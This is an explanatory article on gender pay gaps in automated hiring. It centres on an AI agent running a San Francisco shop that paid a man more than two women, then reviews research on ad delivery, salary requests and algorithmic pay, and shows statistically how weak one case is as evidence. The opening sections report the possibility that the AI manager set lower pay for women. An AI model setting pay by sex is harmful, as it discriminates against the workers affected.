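# Gender pay gaps when AI does the hiring: how to test for them, and what a single case can show

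## An AI shop manager that paid a man more than two women

Employers now use software to screen job applicants, place them in jobs and sometimes set their pay, and each of those steps can open, widen or close a gap between what men and women earn. Some of these programs are language models, which are AI systems, such as Claude or GPT, that developers train on large amounts of text and that answer written requests. At least one company has let language models run small businesses, with access to email, a phone line, money and some form of memory. These AI managers hire staff and set their pay. In April 2026, one that ran a gift shop in San Francisco was paying a male employee $24 an hour and two female employees $22.

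### The shop and its staff

The shop is Andon Market, on Union Street in the Cow Hollow neighborhood. It belongs to Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how well AI systems run real businesses. The New York Times described the arrangement that April in an article reprinted in The Star as *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in a bank account. They then gave an AI manager, Luna, a debit card and told it to turn a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from the AI company Anthropic.

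Luna needed human staff because it cannot stock shelves, unlock a door or watch for shoplifters. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that Luna wrote a job listing, posted it on Indeed and other sites, invited 20 candidates to a phone interview and made offers to a handful of them. Some offers followed a single call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna's hiring standard seems to have varied a good deal. Petersson told ABC that Luna sometimes offered a job after about three minutes and at other times turned away people with very good résumés. Backlund recalled that it passed over candidates who knew a lot about AI because they had no retail experience. Both founders said they only watched the hiring process.

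According to the Times article, Felix Johnson, 30, earned $24 an hour, while the other two employees, both women, earned $22. When the newspaper asked about pay, Luna said Johnson had more experience. Johnson said he had long worked in retail. The local news site SFist ran the story under the headline "AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less", which leaves out Luna's explanation.

Each woman earned $22 an hour to Johnson's $24, or 91.7 cents for every dollar he earned, a gap of 8.3%. Over 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, he would make $48,000 and each woman $44,000, a difference of $4,000.

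The national gap is more than twice as wide. The US Census Bureau's *Income in the United States: 2024* (2025) put median earnings for full-time, year-round workers at $71,090 for men and $57,520 for women, or 80.9 cents for women for every dollar men earned. These figures cover everyone from surgeons to cashiers, so part of the gap reflects the different jobs that men and women hold. The shop comparison is much narrower, with three people behind one counter, and an 8.3% gap between people who do the same work could be more serious than a 19% gap across a whole economy.

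### What the reporting leaves open

The three employees may not have done the same work. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) calls Johnson the "store lead". If that job title brought extra duties, they might explain the two-dollar difference even if neither experience nor gender was a factor. But Axios mentions only that attendants like him greet customers, restock shelves and make the place feel human, which any shop assistant might do. Luna's answer to the Times, as the newspaper reported it, cited Johnson's experience and didn't mention a different job.

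Even the number of employees is uncertain. The Times counted three. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Luna had hired two full-time workers, and Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's own voice from 13 days into the project, names only Felix and Kaia as hires. Two full-timers and one part-timer would reconcile these accounts, and Pirate Wires (2026) reported in August that Luna had hired three people, one of whom had worked part-time from the start. But Pirate Wires does not name the part-timer and calls him "he". He may be Johnson, in which case the best-paid employee was working part-time. Otherwise the shop employed a second man, and the Times' count of one man and two women was wrong or incomplete. A second man would break the pattern if he earned $22 and strengthen it if he earned $24.

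The Times treated the wages as Luna's decision and asked Luna to account for them. In its post, Luna lists hiring among the things it controls and says it makes most of its daily decisions without human input. But Andon Labs is the legal employer of every worker, on guaranteed pay, and Petersson has said that the company would step in over an illegal or unethical decision, as The Next Web reported. The company got involved in August, after an employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It told Luna to look up its own forgotten attendance policy, then reviewed and carried out Luna's recommendation to dismiss the employee. In an interview with Sherwood News, *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that it takes major decisions to the company for sign-off and named an Andon Labs staff member who handles "approvals on certain things". It is unknown whether anyone there looked at the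 three wage offers before they went out. If someone did, the difference is partly a human decision, but Andon Labs, as the employer, would have to answer for it either way.

The evidence that would help most has not appeared in public:

- the women's work histories
- the pay that each applicant asked for, if Luna asked
- the rates that Luna offered to candidates who never joined
- the saved records from the moment when Luna fixed each wage

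Johnson's remark about his years in retail supports Luna's claim that he has experience, but not that he has more than the women, whose experience nobody has published anything about. Backlund's account of the hiring suggests that Luna may have required retail experience of everyone. If so, the women had some too, and the open questions are how much more Johnson had and whether that was worth two dollars an hour. It is also hard to know how far to trust a language model's explanation of its own past decision, especially when that model lost track of its own staff handbook.

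Later coverage, which by August had turned to the dismissal, has not filled these gaps. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, mentions the pay difference only in a link to SFist's April headline, and KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, a podcast episode from December 2026, centers on the firing and its aftermath. KQED's photograph of the shop's tablet shows Luna's model listed as Claude Fable 5.2. Andon Labs has evidently replaced the language model behind Luna, so anyone who tested Luna today would be testing a different model from the one in place when the shop hired its first staff.

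### The basic terms

The *raw pay gap* is the difference between men's and women's average pay, without adjusting for any other factors. At Andon Market, it is $2 an hour, according to the Times' figures.

The *adjusted pay gap* is the difference in pay that remains between men and women who are alike on stated factors, such as job and experience. Nobody can calculate it for the shop. If a lead's duties are worth an extra dollar an hour and Johnson's additional experience is worth another, the adjusted gap is zero. If the women have the same duties and just as many years in retail, it is the full $2. In a large workforce, an analyst could estimate what each factor is worth, because some leads would be women and some experienced workers would hold junior jobs. Here, the only man in the Times' count is also the reported lead and, by Luna's account, the most experienced of the three, so the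 effect of his gender cannot be separated from the effects of his title and experience. The women's identical wage does not help, because it would fit either a standard rate with a premium for one senior person or a lower rate for women.

The choice of factors to adjust for can also hide discrimination. If Luna made Johnson the lead because he was a man, adjusting for job title would make the pay gap disappear from the results even though discrimination caused it.

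A *comparator* is a worker of the other sex who does equal or similar work and whose pay an employee compares with her own. Johnson is the obvious comparator for the two women. One comparator can be enough for a claim to proceed, as in a California case described in *Trial Court Should Not Have Dismissed California Equal Pay Act Claim* (Deschenaux, 2022). A sales manager at a large retail company showed that a man, her former supervisor, had earned more than she did in the same positions. The company replied that women in her job earned more on average than the men, and that some of the men earned less than she did. The appeals court still let her claim go ahead. Deschenaux explains that once an employee shows such a difference, the employer has to prove that one of four exceptions in the statute permits it.

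One comparator can therefore be enough to require an employer to explain a pay difference, but that is far from a finding of discrimination. The two innocent explanations for Johnson's wage would affect such a claim differently. If he was a lead with real extra responsibilities, he may not have been doing similar work, in which case he would not be a comparator. If he had the same job and more experience, he would still be a comparator, and Andon Labs would have to prove that the experience justified the difference. None of the coverage mentions a complaint by either woman.

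*Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of their sex. Luna would have done this if it offered someone $22 because she was a woman, when it would have offered a man with the same history $24. It would need some sign of the applicant's gender, and a first name is usually enough. When Sherwood News asked about an applicant who mentions that she is pregnant, Luna replied that it could not base the decision on her pregnancy because federal and California law forbid it. The reply states the rule correctly, but it is weak evidence about Luna's conduct, because a system can recite a rule against discrimination and still make lower offers to women.

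*Disparate impact* occurs when a rule that does not mention sex disadvantages one sex without sufficient justification. Luna's preference for retail experience is the kind of rule to examine. If a chain of shops added 50 cents an hour for each unbroken year in retail, women who had taken time out to raise children would tend to start on less, even though the software applied the same formula to everyone. Whether that amounts to disparate impact depends on how well the extra years predict better work. Detecting such an effect also requires far more than three employees, because it means comparing groups.

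### Three separate questions

The dispute over Luna's wages involves three separate questions: whether gender affected Johnson's pay, whether Luna tends to offer women less, and whether AI managers in general do. Luna may have paid Johnson more only because of his experience and still tend to offer women less over hundreds of hires. Gender may also have influenced one offer without Luna consistently favoring men or women. Neither the $2 difference nor the explanation about experience is enough to show whether AI managers in general treat women fairly.

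- **Was this difference due to gender?** This concerns three wages in one shop in the spring of 2026. The evidence for it lies in the applications, the interviews and the offers, most of which only Andon Labs could supply.

- **Does this system tend to pay women less?** Here the subject is Luna as Andon Labs set it up that spring, with its particular model, instructions and tools. An answer takes many decisions by the same system, about applicants who differ in gender and in nothing else. Researchers have run tests of that kind on Claude Sonnet 4.6, though without the shop around it.

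- **Do such systems in general pay women less?** This covers other language models, other employers and other kinds of hiring software, and it needs evidence from many of them. Andon Market would be a single entry in that count.

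## How automated hiring and pay-setting can produce a pay gap

An applicant has to see an advertisement, pass screening and get a particular job before being offered a wage, and software may control any of those steps. After the hire, a formula may keep changing the person's pay. A pay gap can start at any of these points and carry over into the next.

An automated system can produce a pay gap by responding to a *gender cue*, which is anything that indicates a person's gender, such as a first name or a pronoun. For example, it might lower its offer when the applicant's name is Emily. A gap can also arise without gender cues if the system uses information that differs between men and women on average, such as past pay or the salary they request, so hiding names would not prevent it.

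### Who sees the advertisement

Platforms such as Facebook sell advertising space by auction. Whenever someone loads a page, advertisers bid to show that person an ad, and the platform weighs each bid together with its estimate of how likely the person is to click. An employer can target men and women equally and still lose most of the auctions for women. If it bids 20 cents a click while a homeware retailer bids 25 cents for women and 15 cents for men, and everything else is equal, only men will see the job ad.

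Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found this kind of imbalance in a real campaign. They worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and math to run the same Facebook advertisement in 191 countries, aimed at all adults in each. Facebook showed it to men about 2.53 million times and to women 1.98 million times, so men got 28% more views. Among people aged 35 to 44, men got 45% more.

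Women clicked on the ad in 0.167% of views, compared with 0.131% for men, so an algorithm designed only to maximize clicks should have favored women. Women also made up 54% of American Facebook users. The gap between how many men and how many women the ad reached had no reliable link to how many women in a country worked or went to school.

Facebook advised advertisers to bid about five cents more per click for women than for men, when the average suggested bid was 45 cents. The premium was largest for women aged 25 to 44. Women's clicks may have been priced higher because they were worth more to advertisers. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to put something in their shopping carts.

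Smaller repeats on other sites also got more views from men than from women: 38,000 to 26,817 on Google's display network, 66,243 to 52,363 on Twitter, and 9,595 to 1,560 on Instagram, where men were also more likely to click.

The campaign made no distinction between men and women. Gender still affected it because the platform records gender and other advertisers pay more to reach women. Lambrecht and Tucker tried the obvious remedy, a second campaign for women only, but Facebook rejected it because the platform does not let job advertisements exclude either sex.

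The researchers could not observe the auction directly, and they call their price explanation suggestive rather than conclusive. The test also dates from 2016, and the ad offered information about careers rather than a vacancy with a stated wage. The test is good evidence that a neutral campaign can reach fewer women. The link to lower pay is an inference, though a small one, because women who never hear of a well-paid job can't apply for it.

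### Who passes screening

Screening software ranks or rejects applicants before anyone talks to them. If it has their names, it can directly treat women differently. Without names, it can still disadvantage women through what it has learned from earlier hires. Suppose an employer trains a model on the résumés of its successful store managers, most of whom are men. The model may score applicants higher for details that are more common on men's résumés, such as a particular sport or experience in a male-dominated trade, whether or not those details predict good work.

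Screening affects pay only by keeping people out of jobs. If the software rejects too many women for cashier jobs that all pay the same rate, the shop ends up with fewer women but no pay gap. If it does the same for manager jobs, the rejected women may take lower-paid work elsewhere, and the gap will show up in national figures but not on this employer's payroll. A screen that is harsher on women can also hide unequal treatment after hiring, because the women who pass may be better qualified than the men they work with, and equal pay would then undervalue them.

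Not every hiring process filters out women. Roussille (2024), in *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, studied Hired.com, a recruitment site mainly for engineers where firms look through candidates' profiles and send interview requests. Women received about 0.4 fewer requests than men, mostly because fewer of them were looking for software engineering jobs, which attract the most interest. They received about 0.2 more requests than men with similar résumés. After an interview, women were as likely as men to get the job.

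### Which job or grade they get

Suppose a chain pays every store lead $24 an hour and every assistant $22. It hires ten men and ten women, and its software assigns five of the men and two of the women to lead jobs. The men average $23 an hour and the women $22.40, a raw gap of 60 cents, although everyone with the same title earns the same. Adjusting for job title would remove the gap, which is why payroll auditors disagree about whether to do so.

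The software could have used names or previous job titles to sort these people. Using job titles would repeat the decisions of earlier employers, including any that held women back. The software could also have produced a gap by using availability for late shifts, if fewer of the women could work them.

Recruiters can also treat men and women alike on pay but differently on grade in the same decision, and a check of salaries alone would miss the difference. *Negotiation, Employer Demand, and Gender Disparities* (Chotiputsilp, Kim and Van Effenterre, 2026) found that when job candidates bargained hard, recruiters raised their pay offers by about the same amount for men and women but became much more willing to recommend the men for senior positions.

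### Pay predicted from past pay

An employer unsure what to offer an applicant may use software to predict the applicant's market value. The simplest method starts from the applicant's last wage. If a man earned $22 in his previous job, an equally able woman earned $20, and the software adds 10%, it will offer him $24.20 and her $22. Her old employer may have underpaid her, and the new one now underpays her too, even though the calculation doesn't use her sex.

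More elaborate systems estimate pay from the wages of thousands of other people. If something in an application suggests that the applicant is a woman, such a system can produce a lower estimate because the women in its data earned less. Basing her offer on that estimate would be disparate treatment, even if the estimate accurately predicts what she would earn elsewhere.

Human recruiters make similar guesses. In the experiment by Chotiputsilp and colleagues, recruiters estimated that candidates with female names currently earned about $650 less than candidates with male names and comparable résumés, on salaries of around $131,000. The difference is small and only borderline significant, but such guesses matter because recruiters rely on them. In the model fitted to the recruiters' decisions, the benchmark for a salary offer had a weight of 0.91 on what the candidate could supposedly earn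 elsewhere and 0.09 on the employer's own scale.

If every employer considers what others would offer, a few prejudiced ones can lower women's pay at the rest. In a model built by Tadjfar and Wang, two economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a small number of firms offer women less. Women then have weaker alternatives, so firms with no prejudice can also hire them for less, and do. Tadjfar and Wang also ran an experiment with recruiters and found that firms do expect other firms to offer women less. Software that learns pay from market data would learn these lower offers, and nobody would find where they began by inspecting one employer's system.

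### What applicants ask for

Many employers ask applicants to name a salary. On Hired.com every candidate must name one, and firms see it before they propose a salary. Among more than 110,000 candidates, Roussille found that women asked for 6.6% less than men overall and 2.9% less, or $3,830 a year, than men with comparable résumés.

In mid-2018, the site changed one field on its form for San Francisco software engineers. The desired salary field, previously empty, now showed the median salary that firms had offered over the previous 12 months to people with the same location, job title and experience. Candidates could overwrite it.

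Women's pay requests rose by 3.2%, while men's barely changed. The gap between similar candidates closed, even among those with more than ten years' experience, where it had been close to 5%. Candidates did not cluster at the suggested figure, so most seem to have used it as information rather than leaving it in place. Roussille concludes that women had underestimated what employers would pay them. More than 80% of the site's candidates were men, so the median largely reflected what firms offered to men.

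Other research on tech workers suggests that better information helps women more than men. In *Pushing the Envelope*, Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) sent some job seekers a short message that encouraged them to negotiate and told them how often people try and how often they succeed. The message raised the share who negotiated from 53.7% to 61.0%. The effect was about three times as large for women as for men, although the study included too few women to make that comparison precise. Women also received lower first offers, so their requests cannot account for the whole difference in pay.

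The software on Hired.com did not need information about gender to pass on the gap in salary requests or to close it. An AI manager that asks each applicant over the phone what they hope to earn works like the empty salary box, and one that first tells everyone the going rate works like the prefilled box.

### How the offer answers the request

A gap in requests becomes a gap in pay only to the extent that offers follow requests. Take a formula that gives equal weight to the market rate and the applicant's request:

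offer = ½ × market rate + ½ × request

A pay-setting formula gives equal weight to the market rate, $24 an hour, and the applicant's request. A man who asks for $25 gets $24.50, and a woman who asks for $23 gets $23.50. She earns $1 an hour less, or $2,000 over a year of full-time work, even though the formula doesn't use gender. The difference in pay equals the difference in requests multiplied by the weight on the request, so it ranges from zero at a weight of zero, when both earn $24, to the full $2 at a weight of one.

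The formula could also have produced the wages at Andon Market. With the same market rate, it would pay Felix Johnson $24 if he asked for $24, and the two women $22 if each asked for $20. But nothing suggests that Luna used such a rule.

Hiding names from this system would not change its offers. Submitting the same application under a man's name and a woman's name would not reveal the pay gap either, because both copies would contain the same request and receive the same offer. The gap appears only when requests differ as real men's and women's requests do.

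An employer might defend the formula by saying that anyone can ask for more. That defense is weaker if women ask for less because they know less about the going rate, since the employer is then paying people more for knowing the going rate rather than for doing better work.

On Hired.com, the weight on the request was close to one. Roussille estimates that when the new box led candidates to request 1% more, firms offered about 0.91% more. Before the change, firms across the site offered women 2.2% less than men with comparable résumés, but the gap disappeared when Roussille also controlled for requests.

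That disappearance is weak evidence by itself. Taking requests into account also removes most of the apparent reward for a degree or a current job, because people with better credentials ask for more, but that doesn't mean credentials don't matter. The change to the form is stronger evidence. Hired.com did not tell firms about it, so they saw only that women were asking for more. Among San Francisco software engineers, the gap in offers went from 2.5% in men's favor to 0.3% in women's favor. Women received no fewer interview requests than before. Final salaries moved the same way, but there were too few hires for a precise estimate. Roussille had no comparison group that kept the empty box, so she relies on how sharply the gap closed when the form changed.

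#### How recruiters respond to hard bargaining

People average a pay request with the market rate and also draw conclusions about the person who made it. Chotiputsilp and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which conclusions people draw. The experiment gives a human benchmark for judging software.

Between May and November 2024, the researchers hired 493 recruiters and human resources professionals through a real platform for contract work. They presented the job as paid consulting for a software company that needed to settle its pay offers. Each recruiter assessed 16 software engineers who had passed a technical test and received an informal offer of $130,000. The researchers varied the candidates' names, so that similar résumés appeared as a man's or a woman's. They also varied the counteroffers, some of which were within the company's range of $115,000 to $155,000, while others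 exceeded it and were about $28,000 higher on average. For each candidate, the recruiters recommended a salary and judged suitability for a senior position, and they could reject the application. The study produced 7,749 assessments.

| Recruiters' judgment | Women, counteroffer within range | Change when above range | Men, counteroffer within range | Change when above range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
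| Salary offer | $138,123 | +$14,374 | $138,247 | +$14,735 |
| Recommended for senior position | 59.0% | +5.8 points | 55.4% | +11.6 points |
| Application rejected | 6.6% | +5.9 points | 8.7% | +3.3 points |
| Technical skills rated high | 81.0% | +0.4 points | 79.0% | +3.4 points |

Hard bargaining raised salaries about equally for men and women, and the small difference could easily be chance. But it helped men twice as much as women on seniority. This may be because recruiters took a high counteroffer as a sign of ability in a man but not in a woman, as the skill ratings suggest.

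Over all the assessments, recruiters recommended men and women for senior positions at almost the same rate, 61.6% and 61.9%, so these results do not show a general preference for men. Women did better than men when they asked for less and slightly worse when they asked for more. The treatment of men and women on salary was also equal only on average. The researchers identified some recruiters who leaned toward men when naming their favorite candidates. When a woman bargained hard, these recruiters raised her salary offer by about $1,600 less than a man's.

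The experiment also tested pay transparency. The researchers told about half of the recruiters that the job advertisement had stated the salary range and told the rest that it had not. Without a posted range, a high counteroffer raised a man's chance of a senior recommendation by 15.7 percentage points and a woman's by 4.7. With a posted range, the figures were 8.7 and 6.8. The difference shrank from 11.0 points to 1.9, mostly because men gained less from a high counteroffer. Recruiters' beliefs about the candidates hardly changed, and the researchers conclude that transparency worked by limiting recruiters' discretion. Transparency did not narrow the difference in rejections.

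The recruiters' behavior seems to contradict the evidence from Hired.com, where women who asked for more were not penalized. The size of the requests may explain this. Women on Hired.com raised their requests by about 3%, which only brought them level with men's. In the recruiter experiment, the high counteroffers were about 20% above the modest ones. Chotiputsilp and colleagues estimate that a woman does best with a counteroffer about 12% above the first offer, and a man with one 20% to 30% above it. An increase as small as the one on Hired.com is well below both levels. The two studies also looked at different decisions, since firms on Hired.com were deciding whom to interview and at what salary, not whom to make senior.

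A simple formula like the one above could not treat a high pay request as a sign of talent only in men, because it is not given the applicant's gender and does not assess talent. A language model that reads an application with a name on it can infer gender and assess talent, but only tests on the models themselves can show whether it responds as the recruiters did.

### Pay after the hire

When everyone gets the same percentage raise, a gap in starting pay stays the same as a percentage but grows in dollars. If the two applicants on $24.50 and $23.50 both get 3% a year for five years, they will earn $28.40 and $27.24, a gap of $1.16 instead of $1.

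Other formulas create a gap of their own. Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), in *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, studied more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Neither Uber's pay formula nor its system for assigning riders used the driver's gender, yet women earned roughly 7% less per hour. Uber's own chief economist, Jonathan Hall, was among the researchers. In Cook and colleagues' account, three factors explain the whole gap:

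- **Experience** explains a third of it, or about 2.3 percentage points. Drivers earn more as they learn how to use the platform, and the average man had driven for Uber longer.
- **Speed** explains half, or about 3.5 points. Men drove 2.2% faster.
- **Location** explains the rest, a little over one point. Men drove more in places with shorter waits and higher surge pricing, which is the extra that Uber charges when demand is high.

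The raw gap was 7% and the gap adjusted for these factors was zero, which rules out a formula that paid women less for the same driving. The formula could still be unfair, because Uber chose what to reward. Paying for completed trips rewards speed, and a company that cared more about safety might not want to do that. Location is harder to judge, because the published abstract refers to drivers' "preferences and constraints". A woman who avoids a busy nightlife district because she likes the suburbs is choosing where to work, but one who avoids it because passengers there have threatened her is losing money to a risk that fewer men may face.

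### Individually tailored wages

The Uber formula that Cook and colleagues studied applied the same terms to every driver. Newer software can set different terms for each worker by collecting data on how they work, sometimes minute by minute, and using it to adjust their rate, bonus or penalties. The law professor Veena Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón call this "surveillance pay" in *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages*, a paper from the Washington research center Equitable Growth. Some of the systems they describe set pay bands and bonus tiers for a whole workforce, while others calculate each person's wage in real time.

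The practice began with ride-hailing and food delivery. To see how far it has spread, Dubal and Negrón reviewed 500 companies that sell AI for managing workers and judged 20 very likely to be enabling it. Most of these 20 served customer service, health care or several industries at once. Sixteen connected their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most did not show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay, and only a few let them contest a decision.

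Dubal and Negrón argue that such systems may deepen existing pay gaps between groups. They are concerned partly about software that tries to predict the lowest pay a worker will accept. Suppose it predicts that a man will quit if he earns less than $24, and that a woman who needs a job near her child's school will stay for $22. It can then set each person's pay at that minimum. It doesn't need data on her gender, only on her commute and the shifts she has turned down. If women have fewer alternatives on average, the result is a pay gap. The gap would also be hard to spot, because when everyone's pay differs and keeps changing, workers have no standard rate to compare with their own.

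Some vendors reply that their software bases pay on an objective analysis of performance. If the measurements were good, that would improve on a manager's hunches or on a formula that rewards bold requests. But Equitable Growth describes a company that measured its delivery drivers' safety badly. The AI cameras in its vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some drivers lost bonuses as a result. Many vendors also apply identical targets to different roles, without allowing for harder tasks or for a worker's disability. And the Uber study shows that even accurate measures of output can leave women with lower pay.

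Little evidence so far shows that tailored wages widen the pay gap between men and women. Dubal and Negrón cite the 7% gap at Uber, but Cook and colleagues attribute it to differences in how, where and how long men and women drove under the same pay formula, not to software that offered women worse terms. The review of vendors covered what products can do, not what workers earned. To measure the effect, researchers would need an employer's pay records from before and after it adopted such a system.

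Dubal and Negrón doubt that transparency alone would protect workers, and they want lawmakers to ban the use of real-time data to automate pay. Workers in the European Union have used data protection law to get explanations of their pay, but the systems changed too often for the explanations to be useful. This is compatible with the recruiter experiment, in which transparency did help, because the employer there had published a fixed salary range before anyone applied. A worker whose rate changes from shift to shift has no such figure to hold the employer to.

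## What one pay difference can and cannot prove

The wages at Andon Market are consistent with several of these mechanisms, but also with a manager that ignored gender and happened to pay its one male employee the most. The strength of the evidence for bias depends on how often an unbiased manager would produce the same pattern.

### How often chance produces the pattern

Suppose someone writes $24, $22 and $22 on three cards, shuffles them and deals one to each employee. Each employee is equally likely to get the $24 card, so Johnson, the only man, gets the highest wage one time in three.

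The same reasoning works for larger groups. Rank the wages of m men and w women from highest to lowest and note which places the men hold. If the cards fall at random, every possible set of m places is equally likely, and only one of those sets consists of the top m places. The chance that every man outearns every woman is therefore:

1 ÷ (number of ways to choose m people from m + w)

| Men | Women | Ways to choose | Chance that every man outearns every woman |
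|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 33.3% |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 16.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 5% |
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 1 | 19 | 20 | 5% |

Ties among the men or among the women don't change the probability, as long as the lowest-paid man earns more than the highest-paid woman. The size of the gap doesn't change it either, since a $40 card would also have gone to Johnson one time in three. If seeing every woman outearn every man would have been equally striking, that outcome counts too, which doubles the chance from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 for three men and three women.

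Researchers often treat a result as notable if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. In a shop with one man and two women, no set of wages could meet that standard on this test, even if Luna had deliberately paid the women less because they were women.

It also matters that we aren't sure who worked there. If the shop also employed a second man at $24, two men outearned two women, which happens by chance one time in six. If he earned $22 instead, one of the men would have had the top wage by chance half the time.

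If pay had nothing to do with gender, the chance of seeing this pattern would be one in three. The chance that the manager is unbiased also depends on how biased managers behave and how common they are, but people often misread the first figure as the second.

### How far the pattern should shift an opinion

The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using it:

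posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds describe someone's opinion before they see the evidence, and posterior odds describe it afterward.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a manager biased against women pays the man most in 60% of shops like this one, and an unbiased manager does so in a third of them. The first figure is below 100% because a woman may have much more experience or ask for much more money. The Bayes factor is then 0.60 ÷ 0.333, or 1.8.

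A reader who thought beforehand that there was a 30% chance of bias has prior odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.8 gives odds of 0.77, which is a probability of about 44%. The same calculation can be done with 1,000 imaginary shops, 300 of which have biased managers. The pattern appears in 180 of those 300 and in about 233 of the other 700. Of the 413 shops with the pattern, 180, or about 44%, have a biased manager.

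A reader who started at 10% would end at 17%, and one who started at 50% would end at 64%, so two readers who weigh the evidence the same way can still disagree about Luna.

A different guess about how often the biased manager pays the man most would not change much. Even a manager that always paid him most would be only three times as likely as an unbiased one to produce the pattern, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 3. In Kass and Raftery's rough scale, a factor between 1 and 3 is "not worth more than a bare mention". A later version, which StatLect's *Jeffreys scale* reproduces, labels the same range "anecdotal". With three men and three women, the ceiling would be 20, where Kass and Raftery's category of strong evidence begins.

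These ceilings assume that we know only the employees' gender and pay. Work histories could change the factor in either direction. If men in retail tend to have longer unbroken careers, an unbiased manager that rewards experience might pay the man most in 45% of shops, and the factor would drop to 1.3. If the two women turned out to have more experience than Johnson, an unbiased manager would rarely pay him more, say 5% of the time. With the biased manager still at 60%, the factor would be 12.

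### Why a news story is weaker evidence than it looks

The calculation so far assumes that someone picked the shop at random and then looked at the wages, but reporters write about the shops where they find something striking.

Suppose the same AI manager runs ten shops, each with one man and two women, and a newspaper would report the pattern if it appeared in any of them. If the manager is unbiased, the chance that no shop shows the pattern is (2/3)¹⁰, or under 2%, so the chance of at least one report is about 98%. If the manager is biased, that chance is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or nearly 100%. A reader was almost certain to see such a story either way, so the Bayes factor falls to about 1.02.

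| Shops that could have made the news | Chance of a report, no bias | Chance of a report, bias | Bayes factor | Belief in bias, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 60% | 1.80 | 44% |
| 3 | 70% | 94% | 1.33 | 36% |
| 5 | 87% | 99% | 1.14 | 33% |
| 10 | 98% | 99.99% | 1.02 | 30% |

The facts in such a story can all be true. Slate Star Codex's *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015) opens with real reports of heart doctors who performed needless operations for money, including one in Maryland who did more than 500. The profession is so large that anyone could assemble a list like that, even if cardiologists are no less honest than other doctors.

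Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, describes a salesman selling a box that may contain a diamond. The salesman can say only true things, but he chooses which ones, and he points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A sensible buyer takes into account that the salesman would have kept quiet about any sign that the box was empty.

Counting all the shops solves this problem. Each shop with the pattern multiplies the Bayes factor for bias by 1.8, and each shop without it multiplies the factor by 0.6. If six of the ten shops showed the pattern, the factor would be 1.8⁶ × 0.6⁴, or about 4.4 in favor of bias. If only three did, it would be about 6 in favor of no bias. A headline about one shop with the pattern would be the same in both cases.

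Selection is less of a problem for conclusions about the shop in the story. In the table, the same manager, biased or not, runs every shop. If each shop had its own manager, and only some were biased, the reported shop's manager would still have a 44% chance of being biased, because that shop is one of those with the pattern. But we could learn very little from the story about how common bias was among the other managers.

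There were probably not nine other shops like Andon Market in April 2026. The Star reported that its publicity called it the world's first retail boutique run by an AI agent. But reporters also choose which facts about a single shop to report. Three employees differ in age, race, hours and length of service as well as gender, and some of those differences will line up with pay by chance. A pay gap between a man and two women is more likely to make headlines than one between a morning shift and an evening shift. How much to discount the evidence for this is a matter of judgment, and on these illustrative figures the true factor for Luna's wages probably lies between 1 and 1.8.

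### Reassuring cases are just as weak

If one of the women had earned the $24, the evidence would have pointed toward no bias. On the same figures, a woman earns that wage in two-thirds of shops with an unbiased manager and in 40% of shops with a biased one. The Bayes factor is about 1.7 in favor of no bias, which lowers a 30% belief in bias to 20%. This shift is about as large as the one from Johnson's wage, but in the opposite direction, and should be treated with the same caution.

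Equal pay would not prove whether a manager is biased either. Biased managers sometimes pay everyone the same rate, perhaps because the budget allows nothing else. Suppose unbiased managers pay a flat rate in 50% of their shops and biased managers do so in 40% of theirs. If we initially put the chance of bias at 30%, finding that everyone earned $22 would lower it to 26%. A flat rate can also underpay a woman who has more experience than the man.

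Companies can choose their examples, just as newspapers do. If a vendor has ten shops and invites the press to one where a woman earns the most, that shop is almost no evidence that the manager is fair, because at least one such shop would exist 99.4% of the time even if the manager were biased.

Failing to find bias does not by itself show fairness, especially in a small sample. Kass and Raftery give the example of the basketball player Larry Bird, whose shooting success ranged from 21% to 92% over 44 games. His results were consistent with a constant underlying ability, but a conventional test could not show whether his ability was in fact constant or 44 games were too few to reveal that it varied.

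Even a very large sample can mislead if it combines employers that favor men with employers that favor women. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2021), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious job applications to 108 large companies. On average, the companies contacted men and women at about the same rate. But some favored men and others favored women, and the gap varied a good deal between companies, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

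### When one comparison is strong evidence

A *matched test* is an experiment that gives a decision-maker applications that are identical except for the gender cue. Suppose an employer uses a fixed pay formula that always returns the same offer for the same application. A tester submits an application under the name Daniel and gets an offer of $24, then changes the name to Emily and gets $22. A formula that did not use names would have returned the same offer both times, so the Bayes factor has no upper limit, and this single pair proves that the name changed the offer.

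The proof depends on the comparison being controlled, so that experience and job title cannot explain the difference, and on the system applying the same rule every time, so that chance cannot explain it.

The tester has shown only that this formula responds to these two names. Names suggest age and family background as well as gender, and another pair might produce no gap or the opposite one. The result would be serious for an applicant called Emily, but the tester would need to try more names to show that the formula sets lower pay for women.

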